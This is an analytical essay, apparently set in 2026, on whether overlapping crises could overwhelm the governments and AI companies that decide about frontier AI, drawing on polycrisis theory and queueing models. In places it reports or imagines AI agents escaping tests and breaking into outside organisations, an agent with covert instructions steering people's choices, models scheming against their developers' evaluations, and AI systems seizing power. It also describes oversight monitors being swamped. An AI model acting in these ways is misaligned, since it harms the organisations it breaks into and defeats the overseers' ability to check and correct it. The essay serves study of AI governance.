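# Could overlapping crises overwhelm the institutions that must respond to rapid AI progress?

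## The question and the terms it needs

Governments, regulators and AI companies can handle only so many emergencies at once. If progress in artificial intelligence brings more emergencies, and several arrive together, these institutions could run short of time, staff or legal power. Decisions about frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them) might then come late, turn out badly or never happen. Nobody has tested this overload hypothesis directly, and it rests on several claims that a reader could accept or reject separately.

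### The claim in four steps

1. Rapid AI progress makes crises more frequent.
2. The crises overlap in time.
3. The same few institutions, and often the same few people, must handle them.
4. Past some load, those institutions make worse decisions about frontier AI.

Each step could be false. AI progress might not make crises more frequent, because the tools that find weaknesses also help people repair them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says the AI company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). But attackers can run the same searches, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

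Crises could become more frequent without overlapping if each ends quickly, but they might also trigger one another. Theorists call this a polycrisis when the interaction makes the total harm greater than the sum of the separate harms. Large governments have separate offices for banks, hospitals and computer networks, so a crisis for one office can leave the others working normally. Officials under pressure sometimes make better decisions than they would have in calm times.

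Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 41 percent. A weaker version of the chain depends less on AI, because a hurricane or a bank failure, whatever its cause, needs the attention of the same ministers as an AI emergency.

Overload is not the only possible explanation. An institution may fail to act because it lacks the will or the legal authority, in which case more staff and fewer competing demands would not help. Crises may also build the ability to respond, even as they use it up. Events in 2026 offer some support for both possibilities. After AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) hacked into outside organisations, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the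 rival developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. On that account, the incidents drew leaders' attention to frontier AI, and disagreement was the obstacle to a slowdown.

### Incidents, crises and response capacity

An incident is a single harmful or alarming event that someone has to deal with. A crisis is an event or condition serious enough to require urgent decisions from senior people. An engineer can close an incident by switching off a faulty program, but the same fault becomes a crisis if a minister must urgently decide how to respond. Layoffs that build up over several months can be a crisis without any single incident.

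An institution's response capacity is the skilled staff, leaders' attention, legal authority, money and public trust it can bring to a crisis. These five are limited in different ways. A government can often borrow money within days, but specialists take years to train, and a country can't add a second president when the first has too much to attend to. Legal authority does not wear out with use, but an office may lack a power it needs, such as the power to order a shutdown. Public trust falls after a botched response and can rise after a good one.

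Saturation occurs when demand for a response exceeds the capacity to respond, so that staff delay work, drop it or do it worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) gives an example from inside a developer. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 of the records. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that people ought to read, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear at that rate.

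That figure is probably far too high as a forecast. Fifty is the number that people read in a normal week, which may be well below what they could manage in an emergency, and the paper acknowledges that reviewers could speed up. Its more worrying suggestion is that long delays push a company to let AI systems resolve the flags themselves, which shortens the queue but reduces human oversight. A short backlog is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are keeping up. Human sign-off also doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86 percent of the time.

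Taken literally, counting legal authority as part of response capacity would mean that an office with no power to block a model's release is overloaded by the first request it receives, and that every gap in the law is a case of overload. The test is what the same office would have done in a quiet week. If it would have done nothing then either, overload did not cause the failure.

### An invented week

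Suppose three events happen in one week, and none of them causes another. On Monday an AI agent at an American frontier developer escapes from a test and breaks into a medical supplier's computers. On Tuesday a software fault stops payments at a large bank. On Thursday new figures show a jump in layoffs among office workers.

| Office | AI agent's breach | Bank outage | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
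| White House senior staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal cybersecurity agency | Yes | Yes, until someone rules out an attack | No |
| Treasury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | No | Yes | Yes |
| The AI developer | Yes | Only if the bank uses its model | No |
| Department of Labor | No | No | Yes |

Four of the six offices have at least two emergencies to deal with, and the developer may be a fifth. But the table overstates the overlap. At the Federal Reserve, examiners look into the bank while economists study layoffs, and both groups can work at full speed in the same week. Only the governors have to deal with both. Leaders' attention is therefore the part of response capacity most likely to run short, and the idea that the same few people must handle everything is more plausible at higher levels of an institution.

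Suppose White House staff also face a decision about a frontier AI model. The developer plans to release it on Friday, and the staff have set aside Wednesday to read the test results. They spend Wednesday on the bank instead. The review slips to the following week, after the model is out, without anyone having decided to skip it.

Officials already discuss these subjects in the same meetings. Satariano and Kang, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, describe a September gathering of senior officials around Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to prepare a speech on the European Union's priorities for 2027. AI dominated the agenda. The bloc's new AI czar outlined ways to profit from the technology, and others raised concerns about safety. Nothing suggests that the group was overloaded, but safety and economic growth had to share the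 meeting's time.

### The decisions at stake

According to Pistillo and colleagues, a small number of humans still make the most consequential decisions at frontier AI companies: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers who oversee safety policy, and members of safety committees. The decisions that matter most here are whether to release a model, whether to pause training, what to make public, and whether to rely on safety research that AI systems have done.

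A company's decision to release a model depends partly on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold the company set in advance, which can be hard to tell. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents about a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the safety document for its newest model, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic's tentative view is that this model has not met the threshold. In a filing to investors the next day, Anthropic states that the company has met it, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

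Such judgements can also come late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the company missed a signal, which ambiguous evidence would explain at least as well as a shortage of attention.

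Anthropic is a useful example of pausing because it delayed training when there was no emergency. It moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage) for its next model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reported that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the decision. The people who made it had time to think, and if the overload hypothesis is right, they would choose less well in a week like the invented one.

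Publication involves a trade-off that someone senior has to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would give competitors a roadmap for going faster.

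### The window for AI-assisted alignment research

The decision with the longest-lasting consequences is whether to rely on safety research done by AI. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many researchers hope AI systems will do much of this work. The window for AI-assisted alignment research is the period when AI systems can do that but cannot yet cause catastrophe.

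Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out the plan from inside the UK's AI Security Institute. Call the current system Agent *N*. People and many copies of Agent *N* study its successor and estimate the probability

P(Agent *N*+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent *N*+1, which helps to produce the estimate for Agent *N*+2. People hand over more of the work at each round. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming, and a mistaken estimate at any round passes an unsafe researcher on to the next.

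There is some evidence that the window has opened. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general ability. A paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that giving the agents human-written ideas to start from did not improve the results. The paper's narrower title is more accurate, because existing benchmarks could show whether a fix had worked. METR's finding of low catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models fits the other half of the definition, but only for one company and one kind of risk.

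Sceptics doubt that the window is worth much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the objection that the plan needs early systems that are aligned, or misaligned but still willing to do useful work. It is also uncertain when the window will close. Companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI systems will develop their successors without human involvement, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and oversight would be much harder after that.

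Overload matters because careful human judgement is scarce. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A reviewer has to decide, for instance, whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour outside it, and how much confidence ten results justify when they share the same assumptions. Training AI agents to win human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss, and more would get through if reviewers were tired or absent.

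The window could go to waste even without a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it lasts 78 weeks and a company has 20 people able to make these judgements, which gives 1,560 researcher-weeks. Each crisis takes half of them away for four weeks. Ten crises, even if they never overlap, take up 400 researcher-weeks, about a quarter of the total. Every diversion is reasonable in itself, but the AI agents go on producing results that nobody has checked. The researchers can't make up the time later, because the window closes when AI systems become dangerous enough, whether or not the reviewing is done.

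A crisis may also slow the work that makes AI more capable, which would weaken the argument because the window would stay open longer. Anthropic slowed this work deliberately when it delayed a training run and moved technical staff from building models to securing them. If a breach provoked the same response, alignment research could benefit overall. The effect of a crisis therefore depends on whether it interrupts alignment research or capabilities work more, and this may differ between companies.

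### The pace of AI and the pace of law

The newest measurement of AI progress comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. The Indian Express reported that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives further reasons for caution: the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current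 acceleration to AI assistance. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that AI "leads", doing most of a task under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Law changes more slowly, partly because evidence about the effects of AI takes time to collect and assess, while AI abilities change quickly. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait leave people exposed. Rapid development also makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern. Their own assessment also struggled to keep up. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, and by October its chair and lead writers had issued an interim update, explaining in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that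 one report a year was too few.

On 29 September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which a federal programme would draw up plans for containing dangerous AI systems. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues still described it as a proposal. Over almost the same months, Anthropic made what METR counts as two years of progress. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on the day the senators introduced their bill, in the first year of a two-year legislative session. Legislatures can therefore act within a year when they want to, so a lack of will explains the delay in Congress at least as well as overload does. The delay still adds to the load, because without a law that settles in advance who may stop a training run, and on what grounds, senior people have to work this out case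 by case during the emergency.

### Why the evidence is indirect

A direct test would need two copies of the same institution facing the same decision about frontier AI, one in a calm week and one in a week crowded with other crises, and no such pair exists. Bengio and colleagues note a similar limit in their own field, where evidence on risks from future AI systems relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

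Theory can establish that crises could trigger one another, but not how often they do. Mathematical models of queues can calculate waiting times only after someone supplies the numbers. Statistical studies measure real decisions under heavy caseloads, mostly by officials whose work has nothing to do with AI. Histories of the COVID-19 pandemic or the 2008 financial crisis describe leaders facing several emergencies at once, but so many causes were at work that overload is hard to isolate. Researchers can set the load themselves in exercises and experiments, though these are less realistic. Forecasts record what people expect. Observations of AI companies and regulators in 2026 concern the right institutions, but they cover few events and depend on what companies choose to disclose. Even METR, with access that it called unprecedented, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

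## Theory: how crises trigger and worsen one another

One crisis can cause or worsen another, as when a bank failure puts people out of work. Unrelated crises can also collide because the same officials have to deal with both, as in the invented week. *Has the 'polycrisis' overwhelmed us?*, a European Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the 2024 Davos meeting, describes crises as both competing for policymakers' attention and feeding one another. Theorists of polycrisis have mostly studied how crises cause one another. The overload hypothesis doesn't require these causal links, but they would strengthen it because crises that trigger one another arrive closer together.

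### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

The most developed theory comes from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) begins with a single system, such as the world's banks. Stresses build up in it over years or decades and weaken whatever keeps it stable. A trigger, which is a fast event lasting days or months, then pushes the weakened system out of its normal range. The paper joins stresses and trigger with a multiplication sign because a crisis needs both. A stressed system is fragile but keeps working if nothing triggers a crisis, and a trigger does little damage to a system that isn't already stressed.

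They picture the system as a ball in a basin. Small disturbances jostle the ball all the time, and it rolls back. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a smaller push sends the ball over the edge. The crisis lasts until the ball returns to its old basin or settles in a new one. If it returns and the basin is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

The stresses behind the 2008 financial crisis were a growing trade in opaque securities built on overvalued housing and the many ties between the banks that held them. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers triggered the crisis. Central banks ended it with rescues, very low interest rates and huge injections of money. The world economy then settled into a new state of weak demand and low growth that lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic.

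Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, apply the model to the pandemic. The trigger was the virus's spread to humans, and the stresses included closer contact between people and animals, fast global transport and poor healthcare facilities. In their view, health systems returned to their pre-pandemic state, but with the added burdens of staff burnout and vaccine misinformation. If they are right, the pandemic did not build lasting capacity in healthcare, which counts against the idea that crises leave institutions stronger.

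They also warn against "trigger fixation", the habit of blaming a crisis on the event that set it off and overlooking the stresses that made it possible, such as blaming a wildfire on lightning and ignoring years of drought. An AI company could make the same mistake by fixing the flaw that allowed each break-in while leaving its security team too small to handle the next one.

The spread of AI is one of the 14 global stresses on their list because they think its abilities are outpacing its governance. They connect it to six of nine global systems (infrastructure, the economy, energy, food, the international order, and social order and governance), and they connect no other stress to more. But this count doesn't measure how strong the connections are. They also compiled the list from other organisations' risk reports, so it is better evidence of what forecasters worry about than of what AI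 has done.

The Cascade model defines a crisis by the harm it does, which makes it awkward for studying overload. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that the Cuban Missile Crisis therefore doesn't qualify, since it threatened a disaster without causing one. Yet it occupied the leaders of two superpowers for days. An AI agent that escapes from a test and hurts nobody would also be missing from their maps, although it might take up the time of everyone who decides about frontier AI.

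### How trouble passes between systems

Lawrence and colleagues describe three ways that crises spread. They borrow this account from ecologists who compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems.

**Common stresses.** One slow process can weaken several systems at once. Climate heating makes storms and floods more severe and animal viruses more likely to spread to people. A flood and an epidemic could therefore strike in the same year without either causing the other.

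**Domino effects.** A crisis in one system can supply the stress or the trigger for a crisis in another. Drezner (2023), a critic of the polycrisis concept, gives the example of rising commodity prices that helped set off the Arab Spring uprisings in *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a hypothetical case in which AI automation causes mass unemployment, followed by political instability.

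**Feedback loops.** The effects of a crisis can worsen its cause. A pandemic fills the hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse. Lawrence and colleagues also describe a political loop, in which economic turmoil brings to power nationalist leaders who cut their country off from world trade. This deepens the turmoil, which the leaders blame on foreigners. Lawrence and colleagues see this pattern in Venezuela, Turkey and Zimbabwe, among other countries.

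Simple arithmetic shows why loops are so dangerous. Suppose a crisis does 10 units of harm, and each trip round the loop does a fraction *g* of the harm of the trip before. The total is

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*), if *g* is less than 1.

When *g* is 0.5, the loop doubles the harm to 20. When *g* is 0.9, the total is 100, and when *g* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something breaks the loop. None of these authors estimates *g*, so their diagrams show where a loop could form but not whether its effects would fade or keep growing.

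Loops can also produce a deadlock, in which officials cannot resolve either of two crises until they have resolved the other. From outside, this would look much like overload, since urgent work stops. But extra staff would not help if each office were waiting for the other to act.

Lawrence, Shipman and Collins include overload in their account of what weakens complex systems. As connections multiply, the parts of a system can eventually receive more than they can process. Similarly, hierarchies add layers of managers as they grow, and past a certain size they can't process the information they need to coordinate everyone. They then either break up into smaller organisations or reorganise so that their parts coordinate themselves. Overload at the top may therefore lead to delegation, which would be good if the people lower down have the skill and authority to decide.

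### Bales's threat model

A threat model is a systematic account of how AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, builds one from interacting harms. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, compares his task to that of NASA staff who work out how a space mission could plausibly fail, without trying to prove that it will. His model has three claims:

- **HARMS:** AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
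- **INTERACTION:** Together these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **CATASTROPHE:** The total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

If *H* stands for the amount of harm, INTERACTION says that for two harms A and B

*H*(A and B together) ≫ *H*(A alone) + *H*(B alone).

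To support HARMS, Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. His argument doesn't require all of them to happen. To illustrate the scale, he cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. In the paper, which he finished in February 2025, he called language models' hacking abilities rudimentary. AI agents have since broken into outside organisations, so this part of his case now needs less argument.

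Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades without defending them. He assumes that power will stay spread among many governments, companies and other human institutions. He assumes that change will speed up but remain slow enough for people to engage with it, at least if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions. He also assumes that no AI agent will pursue its goal without limit, as in the thought experiment where a machine conquers the world to make paperclips. These assumptions describe only the starting point, and in his discussion of CATASTROPHE he allows events to overturn them.

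Bales sees three paths from interacting harms to catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control. Competing groups could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in control. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society that could no longer recognise the danger or agree on a response. He admits that all three are speculative.

Late or careless decisions about frontier AI would be a much smaller failure than the one CATASTROPHE describes. The overload hypothesis requires only some version of HARMS and INTERACTION, so a reader who finds CATASTROPHE far-fetched can still take the hypothesis seriously.

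### Exhaustion of societal capacity

Bales argues for INTERACTION by proposing a general mechanism, rather than by examining one pair of harms at a time. He suggests that some harms weaken society's ability to respond to challenges, which makes other harms worse, and he describes four ways this could happen.

1. **Undermining of the social contract.** Unemployment and inequality leave many people competing for a place in the elite. Some of those who fail turn against the system and draw on popular anger, and the unrest weakens the state.
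2. **Exhaustion of societal capacity.** Dealing with some harms uses up what society needs to deal with others.
3. **Elite inaction.** Wealthy people can buy private healthcare and live in gated communities. They notice less of the damage and have less reason to stop it.
4. **Degraded epistemic environment.** Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to know what is happening and to agree on what to do.

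Of the four mechanisms, only exhaustion is overload in the strict sense. Elite inaction is a lack of will, and a degraded epistemic environment produces a lack of agreement. Bales doesn't need to separate the mechanisms, because any of them would support INTERACTION. The difference is crucial for the overload hypothesis, because all four can have the same visible result, an institution that doesn't act.

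According to the exhaustion argument, responding to AI harms would take resources away from other purposes. Companies would have to design safer systems, governments would have to regulate AI and repair the damage, and charities and international bodies would have to help. If AI enabled small groups to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, guarding against them could take a great deal of money and staff. Large enough harms could overload institutions outright. Frequent disasters might also cause disaster fatigue, in which people become less able to recover with each new disaster. Bales thinks defeatism and failing institutions could eventually leave society unable to use even the resources it still had.

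Three mechanisms take effect at different times. People lose opportunities to do other work from the first hour they spend on an emergency. Overload begins only when demand exceeds capacity. Fatigue can persist among the people who responded after demand has fallen.

Overload can make crises interact even when neither causes the other. Suppose an agency has ten response teams, and a cyberattack and a suspected release of a dangerous virus each need six. The agency can handle both fully if they happen months apart, but if they happen in the same week it is two teams short. If each missing team would have prevented £5 million of damage, the overlap causes £10 million of damage that neither event would have caused by itself.

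In the same example, there would be no extra damage if there were twelve teams, if each emergency needed only four teams, or if virologists dealt with one emergency and computer specialists with the other. The logic is sound, but its importance depends on how close institutions already are to their limits and how much they rely on the same people, and Bales estimates neither.

Bales's evidence is also thin. For overload he relies on Britain's experience of COVID-19, which absorbed government, medical and scientific resources and at its peaks left the health system little spare capacity. This is an imperfect guide to AI policy, because hospitals in a pandemic run out of beds and nurses, whereas decisions about frontier AI depend on the attention of a few senior people. The research he cites on disaster fatigue concerns communities, including one in Australia's Blue Mountains, and officials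 may tire differently.

### What the model sets aside

Bales says he is describing how things might go wrong. In footnotes, he mentions interactions that would reduce harm. Dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. Governments might use AI to become more capable. People living through a polycrisis might also grow warier of AI and harder for it to overpower. He sets these interactions aside because he expects harmful ones to dominate in the scenarios that go badly.

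They would, but mainly because that is how he picked the scenarios. This is a reasonable way to find possible failures, and NASA's engineers would do the same. But it doesn't help judge whether crises will exhaust institutions more often than they strengthen them, one of the main points in dispute about overload.

Whether one accident leaves regulators weaker or stronger for the next may depend on timing. An accident takes up their time at once, but the new law or staff it prompts may arrive a year later. Regulators are in a weaker state if another accident happens before then, and better prepared if it happens afterwards. Faster AI progress would make exhaustion more likely if it shortened the gap between accidents, unless legislators also learned to act faster.

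The argument also assumes that AI progress is slow enough for institutions to respond. If AI changed the world in days or hours, even a fully staffed regulator with no other crises to handle would be too late. That outcome would be worse than the one Bales describes, but its cause would be speed rather than exhaustion, so reducing the number of other crises would not prevent it. METR's finding that Anthropic made two years' progress in one weakens the assumption somewhat, although a year still gives people time to respond.

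Exhaustion could also make the assumption fail. Bales expects people to keep up partly by building more agile institutions, but the officials who would build them are often the ones dealing with emergencies. His starting conditions could hold at first and then break down as crises accumulate. This is possible in his model, but he doesn't develop the point.

### Damage that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total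 changes the climate.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals break into household appliances, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. The details are invented and are not evidence of how likely such events are. She uses the story to show how harms that people usually treat as ethical or social policy issues could combine into an existential threat.

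Kasirzadeh's account suggests that crises can exhaust an institution without overlapping if it doesn't fully recover between them. Suppose an agency starts with 100 units of capacity, each crisis uses up 20, and the agency regains 15 afterward. After eight crises and recoveries, it has 60. If it learned enough from each crisis to regain 25, the same eight crises would leave it with 140.

Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags towards collapse, with partial recoveries along the way. She does not estimate how complete real recoveries are or say where the critical thresholds lie. Bales, who regards the two papers as complementary, is more specific about what gets weaker, while Kasirzadeh says more about how failures spread between the economy, politics and the military.

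Recovery may also be incomplete if societies respond to crises in only one way. Peter Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues, whose findings appear in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran* (2026), examined 23 established strategies for living with disruption. Some are adaptation, which keeps essential services going and limits the damage, and others are transformation, which changes the structures that produce the crises. The researchers conclude that societies need both at once. Societies that only adapt get better at coping with crises whose causes remain, while those that only transform risk disruption and resistance when systems are already under strain.

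For frontier AI, adaptation would include fixing the security flaw that allowed the latest break-in, and transformation would include passing a law that settles who may stop a training run. The same experts would probably have to help with both. When incidents are frequent, repairs are more urgent, so work on the law is delayed and the incidents continue.

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, polycrises can also erode the 23 strategies its researchers studied, as when misinformation destroys trust or political division weakens coordination. Societies may then have to keep adapting just to preserve their ability to act. The researchers are uncertain whether the strategies would be enough, particularly for complex and rapidly changing technologies. Because their study maps strategies from earlier literature, it can't show how fast they erode or whether this happens in a particular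 ministry or company.

### The case against "polycrisis"

The word "polycrisis" became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, where it also met criticism. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it on a panel as "just history happening", and the columnist Gideon Rachman wondered whether it meant anything.

Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, made the fullest case. He points out that a large war in Europe, a pandemic, high inflation and democracies turning inward describe the early 1920s as well as the early 2020s. On this reading, Ferguson's phrase becomes a serious objection. Overlapping crises are normal, so someone who predicts that they will overwhelm institutions must explain why this time is different. But Drezner also notes that the world turned much darker a decade later, so the 1920s are not altogether reassuring.

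Drezner's deeper objection is that believers in polycrisis hold two conflicting views. They say that global systems are too complex for anyone to predict how a shock will travel through them, yet they expect one crisis to make others worse. If the effects are that unpredictable, some crises should make others milder, and he found two recent examples. China's strict COVID-19 lockdowns slowed its economy, and weak Chinese demand helped keep inflation from getting worse. When Russia cut energy exports to Europe after invading Ukraine, an unusually warm autumn and winter, probably connected with climate change, reduced the need for heating.

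He also thinks the concept encourages fatalism, because diagrams that connect everything to everything else suggest that little can be done. And he sees it as an updated version of Thomas Malthus's failed prediction that population would outgrow the food supply.

The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that economies and political systems contain buffers that dampen shocks. When supply falls, for instance, buyers cut back, which softens the effect. Smith also argues that weakly linked crises can behave like unrelated investments in a portfolio, where one tends to improve while another gets worse.

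Smith's comparison works better for harm than for attention. Two crises may cancel out economically, but both still need a minister's attention, at least until it is clear that they are cancelling out. Offsetting crises sometimes free officials as well, as when a warm winter reduces an energy ministry's work. But governments can't count on that in advance, so officials still have to meet.

Lawrence and colleagues answered their critics later in 2023. They agree that the word "polycrisis" is useless if it means any coincidence of crises, and that there have been polycrises before, including the oil shocks of the 1970s. They reject Drezner's comparison with Malthus as a misrepresentation. They argue that the world is now more closely connected, citing a sixfold increase in air freight between 1980 and 2020 and a twelvefold increase in the value of world trade in goods, at current prices, between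 1980 and 2022. These connections give crises more ways to spread, but they can also relieve a crisis, as when a country with a failed harvest imports grain. The growth of trade therefore doesn't settle whether crises now spread more easily than they die out.

### A test for interaction

Settling the dispute requires measurements, and neither side has many. Lawrence and colleagues deliberately leave vague how much harm linked crises must do to count as a polycrisis, and they admit that the connections between today's crises remain unclear. The network maps in the World Economic Forum's risk reports don't provide the missing measurements. Lawrence and colleagues point out that the maps come from surveys of business leaders and experts, show only which risks are likely to appear together, and omit cases where one risk makes another less likely.

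Any test of whether crises trigger one another has to start from how often they would overlap by chance. Suppose six crises a year strike at random and independently, and each lasts six weeks. Two or more would be under way about 15 percent of the time. At twelve a year, the figure would be about 40 percent. Doubling the number of crises would therefore more than double the overlap, even without causal links. Only overlap beyond this level would be evidence of such links, and researchers would still need to find out whether one crisis caused another or a common stress caused both.

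The next quantity to measure is the extra harm from the combination:

*I* = *H*(A and B together) − *H*(A alone) − *H*(B alone).

A large positive *I* would support Bales's INTERACTION, and a value near zero would mean the crises merely coincided. A negative value would fit Drezner's examples. Each country or office goes through a given period only once, so researchers would need many comparable cases, such as towns or offices that faced one emergency and similar ones that faced two.

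Even a large positive *I* would not establish overload, because a feedback loop between the crises could produce the same result while every official coped well. To detect exhaustion, researchers would have to measure how long decisions took, how many cases staff dropped and how many errors they made. If performance fell only in offices that handled both crises, and recovered when more people joined, exhaustion would be the best explanation. If offices handling only one crisis were just as slow, overload would not be the cause. If offices handled the next crisis faster, the earlier ones had probably built capacity.

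Measuring recovery time would test Kasirzadeh's idea that damage accumulates. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins treat slower and more expensive recovery as a sign that a system is losing resilience. For a regulator, one could count the weeks after each emergency until routine work returned to its normal speed. If that number rose from one emergency to the next, the regulator would be losing resilience even if its crises never overlapped.

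Frontier AI has had too few emergencies for most of these comparisons. Lawrence and colleagues recommend process tracing in such cases, which means following a sequence of events closely to find out what caused what. In the invented week, an investigator would check whether the staff postponed the model's safety review because of the bank outage or had already decided not to intervene. That would take calendars, emails and candid interviews, which governments and AI companies seldom provide.

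## Models: when demand for a response exceeds supply

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang began it with models of a Copenhagen telephone exchange, and it is now applied to hospitals, factories and airport runways. The theory gives the time work spends waiting, based on how fast work arrives and how fast people finish it. It can therefore show how busy an institution has to be before its decisions come late, and which decisions come late first. It can't show how busy any real institution is, and all the crisis rates and staff numbers below are illustrative.

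### How many crises at once

The earlier estimate that six crises a year, each lasting six weeks, would overlap about 15 percent of the time comes from a standard formula. Let *r* be the average number of crises that start in a year and *d* their average length in years. The average number under way at any moment is *m* = *r* × *d*. If crises start at random and independently, the probability that exactly *n* are under way is

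P(*n*) = *m*ⁿ e^(−*m*) / *n*!

where e is about 2.718 and *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n* (0! is 1). Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution. Suppose each crisis lasts two months. Six a year gives *m* = 1, and twelve a year gives *m* = 2.

| Crises under way | Six a year | Twelve a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

Doubling the number of crises quadruples the time with at least three under way. *Queueing Systems* (Adan and Resing, 2015) shows that this time depends on the average length of crises, not on how the lengths vary, so the table would be the same if half the crises lasted one month and half lasted three. Halving the average length helps as much as halving the number. Twelve crises a year lasting one month each would bring the share of time with at least three under way back to 8 percent.

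Independent streams of crises add together. Suppose a government faces six ordinary crises a year that last two months each, and AI adds three that last four months each. The government would face three or more crises at once 8 percent of the time with either stream alone, and 32 percent of the time with both. AI could therefore cause a lot of overlap without causing most of the crises.

The formula assumes that a crisis lasts no longer when officials are also handling other crises. If overlap lengthened the average crisis from two months to three, then with twelve crises a year, three or more would be under way 58 percent of the time. That extra overlap might lengthen crises further.

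### Delay before capacity runs out

Overlap matters only if the crises compete for the same people. Suppose a team works on one case at a time and can close an average of μ = 10 cases a month. Cases arrive at random, at an average of λ a month, and vary widely in length. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is then 1 / (μ − λ) months, according to the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013).

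| Arrivals a month (λ) | Share of capacity in use (λ/μ) | Average time to close a case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 months |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month |
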